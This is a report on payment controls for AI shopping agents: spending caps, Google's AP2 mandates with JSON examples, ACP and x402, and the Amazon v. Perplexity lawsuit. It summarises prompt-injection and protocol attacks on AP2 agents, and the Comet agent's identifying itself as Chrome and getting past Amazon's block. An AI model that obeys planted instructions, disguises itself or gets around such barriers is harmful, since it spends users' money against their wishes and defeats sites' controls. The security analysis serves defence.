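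How well a spending cap limits losses depends on how quickly the user notices unauthorized purchases. An alert for every purchase keeps their number small if the user is awake and looks at the phone. If alerts are sent only for purchases above, say, $50, an attacker can make ten purchases of $19 without triggering one. An agent can also buy faster than its user reads alerts, and could place ten orders while the user is at lunch.

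The spending limit tends to be larger than most of the agent's purchases require. A user who wants the agent to book a $600 flight has to set a monthly limit of at least $600, and that limit still applies in months when the agent only buys dog food. Lowering it after the trip is sensible, but people will forget. Limits also add up across agents, so a user who gives three agents $200 each has put $600 at risk.

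Prepaid money avoids the refill problem. Robinhood's trading agents can use only what the customer deposits into a separate account, which doesn't refill automatically each month. The equivalent for shopping would be a card loaded with $200 that, once spent, stays empty until the user tops it up. Each top-up would be a form of approval covering many purchases at once.

All of these figures are maximum losses, and refunds or disputes may recover some of the money. Robinhood tells customers that they are ultimately responsible for what their agents buy, but these figures don't show how far customers are actually liable.

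### Commitments and payments that a limit misses

A spending limit counts charges, but a purchase can commit the user to more than its first charge. If an agent signs up for a $15 monthly subscription with a 12-month minimum, the user has agreed to pay $180, but the limit counts only $15 that day.

With a $50 cap and a $200 monthly budget, an agent could sign up for ten of these subscriptions. Together they would cost $150 a month, which is within the budget, so the limit would never block a payment. The user would owe $1,800 over the year. Deleting the virtual card would stop the charges, but the contracts might remain valid, and the companies could demand the rest.

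A free trial costs nothing on the day and starts charging later. Hotels often take a booking without payment and charge a fee if the guest doesn't turn up. In both cases, the agent has in effect spent the user's money before the card network receives a charge large enough to block.

Approval of each purchase doesn't necessarily solve this. OpenAI's wallet shows the items, the total and the card. If the total for the subscription appears as $15, a careful user could approve it and still miss the 12-month term. The approval screen would need to show the full commitment, taken from the shop's terms. But a shop that hides its terms from people will presumably hide them from agents too. A card network could help by limiting an agent's token to a single payment. The first month's payment would go through, and any later charge would need a new approval.

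A limit on one card also doesn't cover other ways to pay. Many people store a card in their shop accounts. An agent that can sign in to such an account with a saved password can pay with the stored card, and neither Robinhood's limit nor OpenAI's approval screen applies to that payment. The user then has to rely on the provider's own rules again.

Shops are in a better position to close this gap. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, Walmart announced in October 2026 that customers would soon be able to set a spending limit for agents or require approval of the agents' purchases. A limit in the shop account would cover every card stored there, as long as Walmart could tell the agent from the customer. Having to set a limit at each shop would be tedious, but users could start with the few where they keep a card. Robinhood's card would be much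 safer with a list of permitted shops and an automatic expiry date. Cross also reports that the payments company FIS has argued for giving agents virtual cards with both features.

### How carefully people approve purchases

Users who approve each purchase can catch mistakes that a spending limit would miss, such as the wrong size, a hotel in the wrong city or an unnecessary purchase at a reasonable price. But this works only if they read what they approve, and the available figures suggest that they often don't.

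Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the prompts, because perfectly attentive users would also have approved 93% if that share of the requests was sensible. The share of bad requests they rejected would be a better measure of their attention.

If users approved bad purchases as often as they approve coding prompts, which is a pessimistic assumption, they would let through an average of 9.3 out of ten bad $50 purchases, for an expected loss of $465. With a $200 monthly budget, the loss would have been smaller even if the user reviewed nothing. The real loss from approving each purchase should be lower than $465, because people probably look harder at requests to spend money than at requests to run commands, but nobody appears to have published a measurement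 for agent purchases.

Older research on browser warnings suggests that design matters a good deal. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. For warnings about a site's security certificate, they continued 70% of the time in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. The two browsers had different users as well as different wording and handling of the warnings, so design may not explain all of the gap, but the gap still counts against the idea that people ignore every prompt.

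A purchase approval concerns an amount of money, which people understand better than a certificate error. Approvals are also less frequent than a coding agent's permission requests, because most people buy a few things a week, while a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Fatigue should therefore be a smaller problem for ChatGPT Wallet at present. The problem would grow if dots took over groceries, household supplies and small renewals, the situation Meta's executives worried about with Muse.

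Face ID proves that the user was holding the phone, which stops a thief or a model from approving a purchase, but it doesn't prove that the user read the screen. It is also quick enough that approving can become a habit. A user who approves an unwanted $2,000 purchase after only a glance loses the full $2,000, because approval alone sets no limit below the card's own credit limit.

Spending limits and approvals protect against different failures, so it is odd that the two products make so little use of the combination. Robinhood lets a customer turn on both, but then the agent can't buy anything without approval. It would probably be better for most people to let the agent spend up to $20 at a time and $100 a month on its own, and to require approval above either limit. Users would then be less likely to approve purchases by reflex, because they would see a prompt only when the amount justified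 reading it.

### Whether per-purchase approval is only a faster checkout

An agent that needs approval for every purchase may seem to have little autonomy. According to the summary accompanying Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), users add a card once and approve each purchase without reentering their payment details. Apple Pay has worked this way for years. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, a Visa executive said the result could feel similar to Apple Pay or Shop Pay, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*.

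Instant Checkout gives this objection some support. It made paying quicker but did not attract many shoppers, so saving a few clicks at the end of a purchase probably matters little to them. The evidence is limited, however, because Instant Checkout also had few merchants, and shoppers on Walmart's own site could buy more items in one order and use an existing account.

A dot that compares flights well can save the user almost all the effort of booking one, even if the user has to approve the payment. Comparing times, fares and baggage rules might take an hour, while the approval takes ten seconds. The approval also lets the user check the result, and many people would want that check for a large or unusual purchase even if they could turn it off.

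The objection is much stronger for purchases that depend on timing. Robinhood's examples include buying from a coveted sneaker release and booking a table at an exclusive restaurant as soon as one becomes available. If a table becomes available at 3 a.m., the user won't see the approval request until morning, after someone else has booked it. Approval also makes the assistant less useful for routine purchases, because approving every bag of dog food saves little effort over ordering it.

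OpenAI evidently agrees that approval of each purchase is temporary. In a statement quoted by Steele, it says it expects users "to be able to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance. It says these purchases would have extra safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of authorization. Its partnership with Visa is also meant to allow spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. The partnership could eventually let OpenAI's coding agents buy computing power for themselves within limits the user sets.

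How much power a payment permission gives an assistant will depend on how narrowly users can write it. "Up to $300 a month on clothing" allows many purchases the user never thought of, and it renews every month. "One pair of these shoes, in size 9, for no more than $300, from one of these two shops, by Friday" allows only one purchase. Both let the assistant buy while the user sleeps and spend up to $300 in the first month. But the narrower permission ends once the shoes are bought, and until then an attacker who hijacks the assistant could do little with it except buy them for the user.

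Each errand would need a separate permission, which the agent could draft and the user could approve with a fingerprint. This would take about as long as approving a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet does now, but the user would approve before the agent starts looking and would not have to be available when it finds something.

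## Google's Agent Payments Protocol and its signed mandates

A narrow permission, such as one to buy a single pair of shoes from either of two shops by Friday, protects a user best if the shop and the card network can check it themselves. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for expressing such permissions as mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what the user allowed an agent to buy or pay.

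Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes the three documents in its first version: an intent mandate for the user's goals, a cart mandate for the order details and a payment mandate to release the money. Version 0.2, published in April 2026, has only two types of mandate, the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate. It also adds support for purchases that the agent completes while the user is away.

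Google announced on 28 April 2026 that it had donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The alliance's payments working group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, is developing AP2 further alongside Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard. A second group, chaired at launch by representatives of CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how people delegate actions to agents, according to the FIDO Alliance. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* points out that the donation helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

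### Signatures, hashes and hidden fields

A person or company that signs documents digitally has two matching keys, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they can give to anyone. Software computes a signature from the private key and the document, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. If somebody changes a limit of $150 to $180 after signing, the check fails. The check shows which key signed the document, but someone still has to vouch for who owns that key.

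AP2 also relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and in practice nobody can find a second document that gives the same string. Putting the hash of a shop's order into a payment permission therefore ties the permission to that exact order.

Mandates use a format called SD-JWT, which lets an agent hide parts of a signed document without breaking the signature. Suppose a user allows purchases from two shops. Before signing, the software replaces each shop's entry with a hash of the entry and a random value, and the signature covers only the hashes. When the agent buys from the first shop, it sends the signed document along with that shop's entry and random value. The shop recomputes the hash and checks that it appears in the document. The first shop sees only a hash of the second shop's entry, and because that hash includes a random value it doesn't have, it can't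 identify the second shop by hashing the names of likely competitors.

### Who signs and who checks

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds the goods, puts the order together and drafts the mandates.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen that shows the user a mandate and asks for approval. It must be ordinary software without a language model.
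- The **merchant** signs the order it is offering and checks that the agent may buy it.
- The **credential provider**, often a digital wallet, checks that the agent may pay and releases a payment token.
- The **merchant payment processor** collects the money and checks that the token belongs to this order.

The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate authorizes one particular order.

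If the user is present, they see the finished order and approve the closed mandates directly, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. If the user will be away, they approve the open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones.

| Document | Who signs it when the user is away | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user's wallet or the agent's provider | Merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user's wallet or the agent's provider | Credential provider, processor and sometimes the network |
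| Order | Merchant | Merchant, against the hash in the mandate |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Shopping agent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Shopping agent | Credential provider, processor and sometimes the network |
| Checkout Receipt | Merchant | Anyone examining a dispute |
| Payment Receipt | Processor | Anyone examining a dispute |

The receipts record whether the merchant and the processor accepted or rejected the mandates, and each contains the hash of the corresponding closed mandate. If the user disputes a charge, these documents show what each party saw. AP2 leaves the rules for settling disputes to others. Some proposals, such as the one in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), would link records across companies more fully.

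An open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key. The public key also lets the merchant tell the agent's signature from the user's, so the agent acts by delegation and does not impersonate the user.

The first two rows of the table don't distinguish between two ways of signing the open mandates. In one, a bank or another outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the user's wallet signs with it. In the other, the agent's provider shows the approval screen and signs with its own key. The worked examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* use the second, which is simpler because the user needs no credential. But the merchant then has only the provider's assurance that the user agreed.

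One company may also play several roles, or all of them. A provider that ran the agent, the approval screen and the wallet would be checking its own work at most stages, and only the merchant and its processor would be independent of it.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. Each party must run its checks in ordinary, predictable code. Unlike Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, a price limit in an AP2 mandate does not depend on the agent remembering it.

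### Buying headphones while the user is away

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Buy me the HP200 headphones in black. Pay at most $150, from Northside Audio or Cable Street Sound, and give up after a week." The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
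      "allowed": [
        { "id": "shop_17", "name": "Northside Audio" },
        { "id": "shop_42", "name": "Cable Street Sound" } ] },
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [
        { "quantity": 1,
          "id": "headphones",
          "acceptable_items": [
            { "id": "hp200", "title": "HP200 headphones" } ] } ] }
  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "iat": 1796126400,
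  "exp": 1796731200
}
```

`vct` gives the type of mandate. `iat` and `exp` are the times of creation and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon on 1 December and noon on 8 December 2026. The open Payment Mandate contains the price limit in cents, the same two shops and a hash that ties it to the Checkout Mandate:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
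      "currency": "USD", "max": 15000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "shop_17", "name": "Northside Audio" },
        { "id": "shop_42", "name": "Cable Street Sound" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open Checkout Mandate)" }
  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "iat": 1796126400,
  "exp": 1796731200
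}
```

The trusted surface shows the user both mandates, and the user approves them with a fingerprint. Three days later, Northside Audio has the headphones for $142 including delivery. The purchase then goes like this:

1. **Order.** The agent fills a basket, and Northside signs an order that lists the item and the total.
2. **Closed mandates.** The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, puts the hash of Northside's order into both and signs them with its own key.
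3. **Payment check.** The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures, the expiry date, the shop and the amount. Since 14200 is less than 15000, it releases a payment token.
4. **Checkout check.** The agent sends Northside the token and the open and closed Checkout Mandates, revealing only Northside's entry in the list of shops. Northside checks that the order is the one it signed, that the item and quantity match and that it is on the list.
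5. **Payment.** The processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and collects $142. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

Other orders would fare as follows:

| Order | Merchant's check | Credential provider's check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black headphones, $142 | Passes | Passes | The agent buys them |
| Black headphones, $142 plus $16 for express delivery | Would pass | Fails, because 15800 exceeds 15000 | No token, so no purchase |
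| White headphones, $142 | Passes | Passes | The agent buys the wrong color |
| Black headphones, $120 from a third shop | Fails | Fails | No purchase |
| Black headphones, $142 on the ninth day | Fails | Fails | No purchase |

The credential provider rejects the $158 order, rather than the shop, because the $150 limit appears only in the Payment Mandate. Hiding the limit from the shop is sensible, since a shop that knew the user would pay $150 would have a reason to charge $149. The protection is weaker if the shop processes its own payments, because it then also receives the Payment Mandate and could learn the limit for future orders.

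The white headphones pass because AP2 compares product IDs, and in this example both shops use `hp200` for every color. The user asked for black, but the agent left that word out of the mandate. If the shops had given each color its own ID, the agent could have listed only the black headphones' IDs, though it could also have listed every color by mistake. AP2 allows new types of condition, so somebody could define one for color. But a merchant must reject any condition it doesn't recognize, so a color condition would block purchases until shops adopted it.

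Product IDs are also ambiguous when a mandate names several shops, because an item entry contains only an ID and a title, not the shop whose catalog the ID comes from. If Cable Street Sound used `hp200` for a different product, an order for that product would also pass.

The agent could also buy the headphones twice. A hijacked agent might place a $142 order with each shop at the same moment, spending $284 in total, and each order would meet every condition. AP2 forbids the agent's software from signing a second closed mandate before it has a receipt rejecting the first, and recommends enforcing this with ordinary code. The credential provider is well placed to notice two payments under one mandate, but the specification only permits it to reject the second. Requiring rejection would be safer, at least when the user has not authorized repeat purchases.

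A user can authorize repeat purchases. One condition sets how often the agent may buy, such as monthly for up to 12 payments, and another caps total spending. This would suit dog food well. The cap never resets, so it avoids the problem with a monthly card limit, which lets the agent spend the full amount again each month.

Withdrawing a mandate is less straightforward. A user who decides on the second day not to buy headphones can most simply tell the agent's provider to delete the mandate. AP2 recommends that providers offer a way to manage active mandates, but the specification doesn't cover managing them through an outside wallet. A short expiry is therefore valuable, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that still lets the agent finish the task. The mandates in its worked example last one hour.

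### What a signature proves

When every check succeeds, the merchant and the credential provider know that the conditions were signed with a key they trust, that the agent named in them signed the order, that the order meets the conditions, and that nobody has altered the documents since they were signed. This is much more than a shop learns from a card number or a bank learns from a correct password.

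The signed conditions may not match what the user asked for, because the agent turned the user's sentence into fields before anyone signed, and the signature covers only those fields. In the headphones example, the signed record would count against the user in a dispute, because it shows approval of "HP200 headphones" and does not include the color black.

The user might also have approved terms without understanding them. The trusted surface is supposed to display the conditions accurately, but a list of conditions is harder to judge than a finished basket because the user has to imagine every order that would meet them. Many people would read "HP200 headphones" and assume the agent had remembered the color.

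A valid signature also doesn't mean that the agent chose well. If Cable Street Sound were selling the same headphones for $119, the $142 order from Northside would still pass. According to AP2's documentation, a hijacked agent may make poor choices, but the conditions limit the worst outcome. This defense is reasonable, because $142 for headphones the user wanted is a small loss compared with a card's credit limit, but it holds only if the conditions were right when the user approved them.

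Some of the translation could bypass the language model. A provider could ask the user to enter the price limit, shops and deadline in a form, and use the agent only to find the product IDs. This would be less convenient than typing a single sentence, but the model could no longer change a $150 limit to $180.

Ordinary software can also get the fields wrong. AP2 defines the price limit in whole cents, but the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, presumably in dollars. A developer who followed that example could set a limit a hundred times smaller than the user intended, and software that read cents as dollars would make the limit a hundred times larger. The example looks like an error in a young document, and the longer examples use cents correctly.

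### Published attacks on AP2

Researchers have attacked both the decisions an agent makes before anyone signs and the rules that connect the signed documents.

Debi and colleagues built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, and the mandates stayed valid throughout. In 10 trials without the attack, it never ranked that product first. In six of the successful attacks, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand.

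In a second experiment, the attacker, posing as a customer, persuaded the system to reveal other people's stored details in two of ten trials. The leak has more to do with the test system than with AP2's signatures, because the researchers used a language model to decide who could see the details. Version 0.2 requires such checks to run in ordinary code.

These experiments were small and used a model from 2025, and newer models resist planted instructions much better. The shopper was also present and had to approve the basket, so the ranking attack influenced the shopper's choice but did not cause an unapproved purchase. An absent user would not be able to object.

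*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) found that a signed mandate could be used more than once, or in a context the user had not approved. The paper proposes a program that checks each mandate as it arrives, ties it to its context and lets it work only once. Neither the context check nor the single-use limit was sufficient alone. Version 0.2 of the protocol addresses some of these problems with its hashes and agent keys.

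*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of version 0.2. It lists 48 threats and rates eight as high risk, assuming no extra safeguards. One researcher assigned the ratings, but eight outside experts who scored a sample of 25 threats gave the same severity level in 111 of 120 judgments. The team also demonstrated all eight high-risk threats in five attacks on a test system it had built.

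In the most instructive of these, a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. One component of the agent, a language model, compares each drafted mandate with the user's request. A software update has loosened this component's instructions, so it now accepts differences that the context seems to justify. The shop writes in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent drafts a Payment Mandate with a maximum of $80 and no list of shops. The approval screen shows the $80 maximum and the lack of a shop list, the user accepts the explanation, and the shop charges $80.

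Several things must go wrong for this to work, including a faulty update and a user who approves $80 after asking for $50. But it doesn't require a forged signature, and the credential provider's check succeeds because $80 is within the signed limit. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary software compare the mandate's maximum with the amount the user asked for and refuse to sign if the maximum is higher. This comparison would also protect a user who approves the mandate without reading it.

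Their other attacks mostly exploit things that AP2 does not sign or leaves to whoever builds the system. In one, a fraudster with a stolen card runs a shopping agent that reports that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. AP2's sample software accepts this report without checking where it came from. In another, an attacker changes one character in the address that identifies the AP2 version, and a carelessly built agent falls back to version 0.1, losing the newer protections against reuse.

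In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break a stated rule. They found 40 previously undocumented problems in four payment protocols, ten of them in AP2.

One of the ten affects the list of allowed shops. AP2's Python software compares shops by ID, but if either ID is blank, it compares the name and website instead. In a test, the software accepted a different shop with the same name and website as the permitted one. A headphones mandate that named the shops without IDs could therefore let an impostor through, unless another check in the payment system caught it. AP2's definition requires the ID, but the short examples in its documentation leave it out.

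Another problem is that the software checks whether a Payment Mandate belongs to the final order only if the developer calling it supplies the expected value. If the developer forgets, the software skips the check and still returns a successful result. Jiang and colleagues caution that their count covers models and software, and does not show that criminals could exploit a working service. Both faults are easy to fix, but no change to the signatures would stop an agent from drafting the wrong mandate.

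### The Agentic Commerce Protocol and x402

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 for use in Instant Checkout. The merchant keeps the official record of the basket, and the agent passes on a payment token limited to one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount and a set expiry time. The agent has little freedom because the items and the merchant have already been chosen. ACP therefore does not need an equivalent of AP2's open mandate for such a purchase, but the token does not record what the user originally asked for.

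x402 lets software pay for things online without an account or a card, typically in stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. When a program requests a paid web page or a piece of data, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The program signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request, and the server delivers once it has verified the payment.

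Each signature authorizes a specific payment, but the protocol does not establish whether the user wanted it. If an agent can sign freely with a wallet's key, it can spend everything in the wallet. Users can limit the damage by keeping little money in it, or by choosing wallet software that enforces a budget.

| | What the user approves | What the agent can then do | Who enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
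| AP2, user away | Conditions for a future purchase | Choose and pay for any order that meets them | Credential provider, merchant and processor |
| ACP, as in Instant Checkout | One purchase | Complete that checkout | The company that issued the token |
| x402 | Depends on the wallet | Pay any server, up to what the wallet allows | The wallet software, if it has limits |

Jiang and colleagues found five new problems in ACP and 13 in x402. In one version of ACP, software can submit a completed checkout without a reference number that identifies repeats, so a retry after a lost connection could place and pay for the same order twice. In three separate x402 programs, the payer's software would prepare a payment using whatever address and amount it received, without checking that the request came from the intended server. An attacker would still have to get a false request past the website's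 normal encryption.

AP2 and x402 can work together. In one example from AP2's sample code, an agent makes a purchase while the user is absent and pays through x402. The mandate sets the conditions and x402 moves the money, which would give stablecoin payments limits that x402 lacks. But stablecoin transfers are generally hard to reverse, so a mistake in the mandate could cost the user more than it would on a card.

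### Evidence of real use

AP2 has a long list of supporting companies, but there is little evidence of people buying things with it. Aviv and colleagues looked for a complete public deployment or prototype and had found neither by August 2026. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol, so the researchers had to build their own test system. Companies may have private trials, and some may have launched since.

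x402 has much more measurable activity. Jiang and colleagues cite its own report of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, or about 2.5 million a day. A count of transactions doesn't reveal how much money moved or how many people were involved, and one program that pays a fraction of a cent for each piece of data can generate thousands. It is good evidence that software pays other software this way, but weak evidence that personal assistants do. ACP has had real shoppers through Instant Checkout, which OpenAI has since scaled back.

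Card payments are probably the main obstacle for AP2. In October 2026, EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, was still developing a way for the companies in a card payment to see what a consumer had authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). These companies do not routinely exchange that information, so a cardholder's bank may have to decide whether to approve an agent's $142 purchase without seeing the mandate behind it.

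Merchants also have several standards to choose from, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that they should not wait for a single winner because there probably won't be one. If so, a user's mandate will work at some shops but not others. Where it doesn't work, an assistant can still buy the headphones with an ordinary card number, but the $150 limit will again depend on the model following the user's instruction.

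## Amazon v. Perplexity and whether a user's permission is enough

A signed mandate can show a shop what a user allowed, but the shop can still turn the user's agent away. Amazon does this, and its lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity produced the first US federal appeals court ruling on whether a website can use anti-hacking law to keep out an agent sent by one of its customers.

### What Comet did in customers' accounts

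Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user who has already signed in to Amazon tells it to buy printer paper. Based on the description in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the purchase works like this:

1. Comet, running on the user's own computer, loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
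3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to add a particular pack of paper to the basket.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and Amazon receives a request from the user's computer.

Amazon sees a customer with a valid login, so this is impersonation in the technical sense.

The two companies had argued about agents before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, which made returns difficult. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent in customers' accounts, identified as Google's Chrome browser.

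Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The complaint also alleges that a Perplexity executive told Amazon that Comet was not "agentic", although the company advertised it as agentic. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025.

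### The case for each side

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's social media accounts in one place, and its users had given it permission to access their Facebook accounts. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures continued from other addresses. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had refused permission. It compared the company to someone who borrows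 a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw that person out despite the friend's permission.

Perplexity had likewise received warnings and bypassed a barrier. Amazon argues in its complaint that a trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (extract in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025).

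Amazon also had practical reasons for wanting to know when an agent was shopping. Kaba's letter cites published attacks in which planted text or a malicious link made Comet act against its user. Amazon stores those users' addresses and cards, and it can't watch for hijacked agents if it can't tell agents from customers. The letter's complaints about the shopping experience, such as Comet not offering to add an item to a delivery already on its way, are less persuasive. They are reasons for customers to avoid Comet more than for Amazon to forbid it.

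Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as the user who sends it. It distinguished the Assistant from crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages in bulk for their owners, because the Assistant uses one person's credentials at that person's request. AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant* quotes Perplexity as saying that software is "becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent". Few people would call a customer's sister a hacker for ordering the printer paper on the customer's laptop when asked to, and Perplexity saw no reason to treat software differently.

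Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising. Amazon sells prominent positions in its search results, and The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* notes that AI shopping tools could threaten that business. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant. It would therefore have a motive to exclude even a perfectly safe agent, though its security concerns may still be sincere.

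Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity for a different reason. Journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that volunteers allow to access their accounts. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a legal brief's warning that Amazon's reading of the law could make that work illegal.

None of this explains why the Assistant had to pass as an ordinary browser. The sister could say who she was if Amazon asked.

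### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, but she considered the question close. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order later that month.

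At a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia.

On 4 August 2026, the three-judge panel lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. It found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's, since only the browser on the user's computer did. It also rejected the idea that Perplexity had accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as a tool, because the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The panel found that the Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law concerns access by a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that, however advanced the Assistant is, "it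 is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. They also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

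The court held that only the user had accessed Amazon, and the user had an account. It did not rule that a user can authorize an agent that the site has forbidden. Power Ventures therefore remains good law for a company that accesses a site itself. The panel also left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

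Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misdescribing to the appeals court what its own servers did. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon was by then relying on contract law instead of hacking law. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did more than the judges believed, the August ruling would lose much of its factual basis. Perplexity entered the last months of 2026 free of the injunction, but the lawsuit was back in the district court.

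### Agents that run in the cloud

The ruling may protect dots, Muse and Instinct much less than it protects Comet, because those three browse from computers in the cloud. When Muse opens an Amazon page, the request comes from a machine that Meta provides. The court's reasoning began with the finding that the AI company's computers never contacted Amazon's, which would not obviously apply here. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use, but a cloud browser can hardly avoid them.

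Meta could still argue that the user is the one accessing Amazon, because the user sent the agent and owns the account. A court might agree, but Power Ventures lost even though it could have made much the same argument about its own users.

It seems odd for the outcome to depend on where the browser runs when the user gives the same instruction and gets the same printer paper. The distinction could also encourage a worse design, in which the agent runs on the user's own computer and may be able to reach private files and every site where the user is signed in. A provider can isolate a cloud browser from all of that.

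The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers quickly buy up scarce tickets. The brokers ran the software, but the company kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what AI companies do for their users, and to treat a company that does too much as the one acting.

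He also asks what happens to the users if Perplexity is not liable. The Ninth Circuit has held that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA, so a shopper who uses a forbidden agent is probably not a criminal. But the shopper has agreed to Amazon's terms and may be breaching a contract. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase such as printer paper. It could much more easily suspend the account, and the customer, not the AI company, would lose access to past orders and subscriptions.

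### How an agent can identify itself

Amazon could enforce its rules against agents alone if they identified themselves. The oldest way to do this is with the user-agent header, a line of text that a browser sends with every request to identify its software. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to send a header that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

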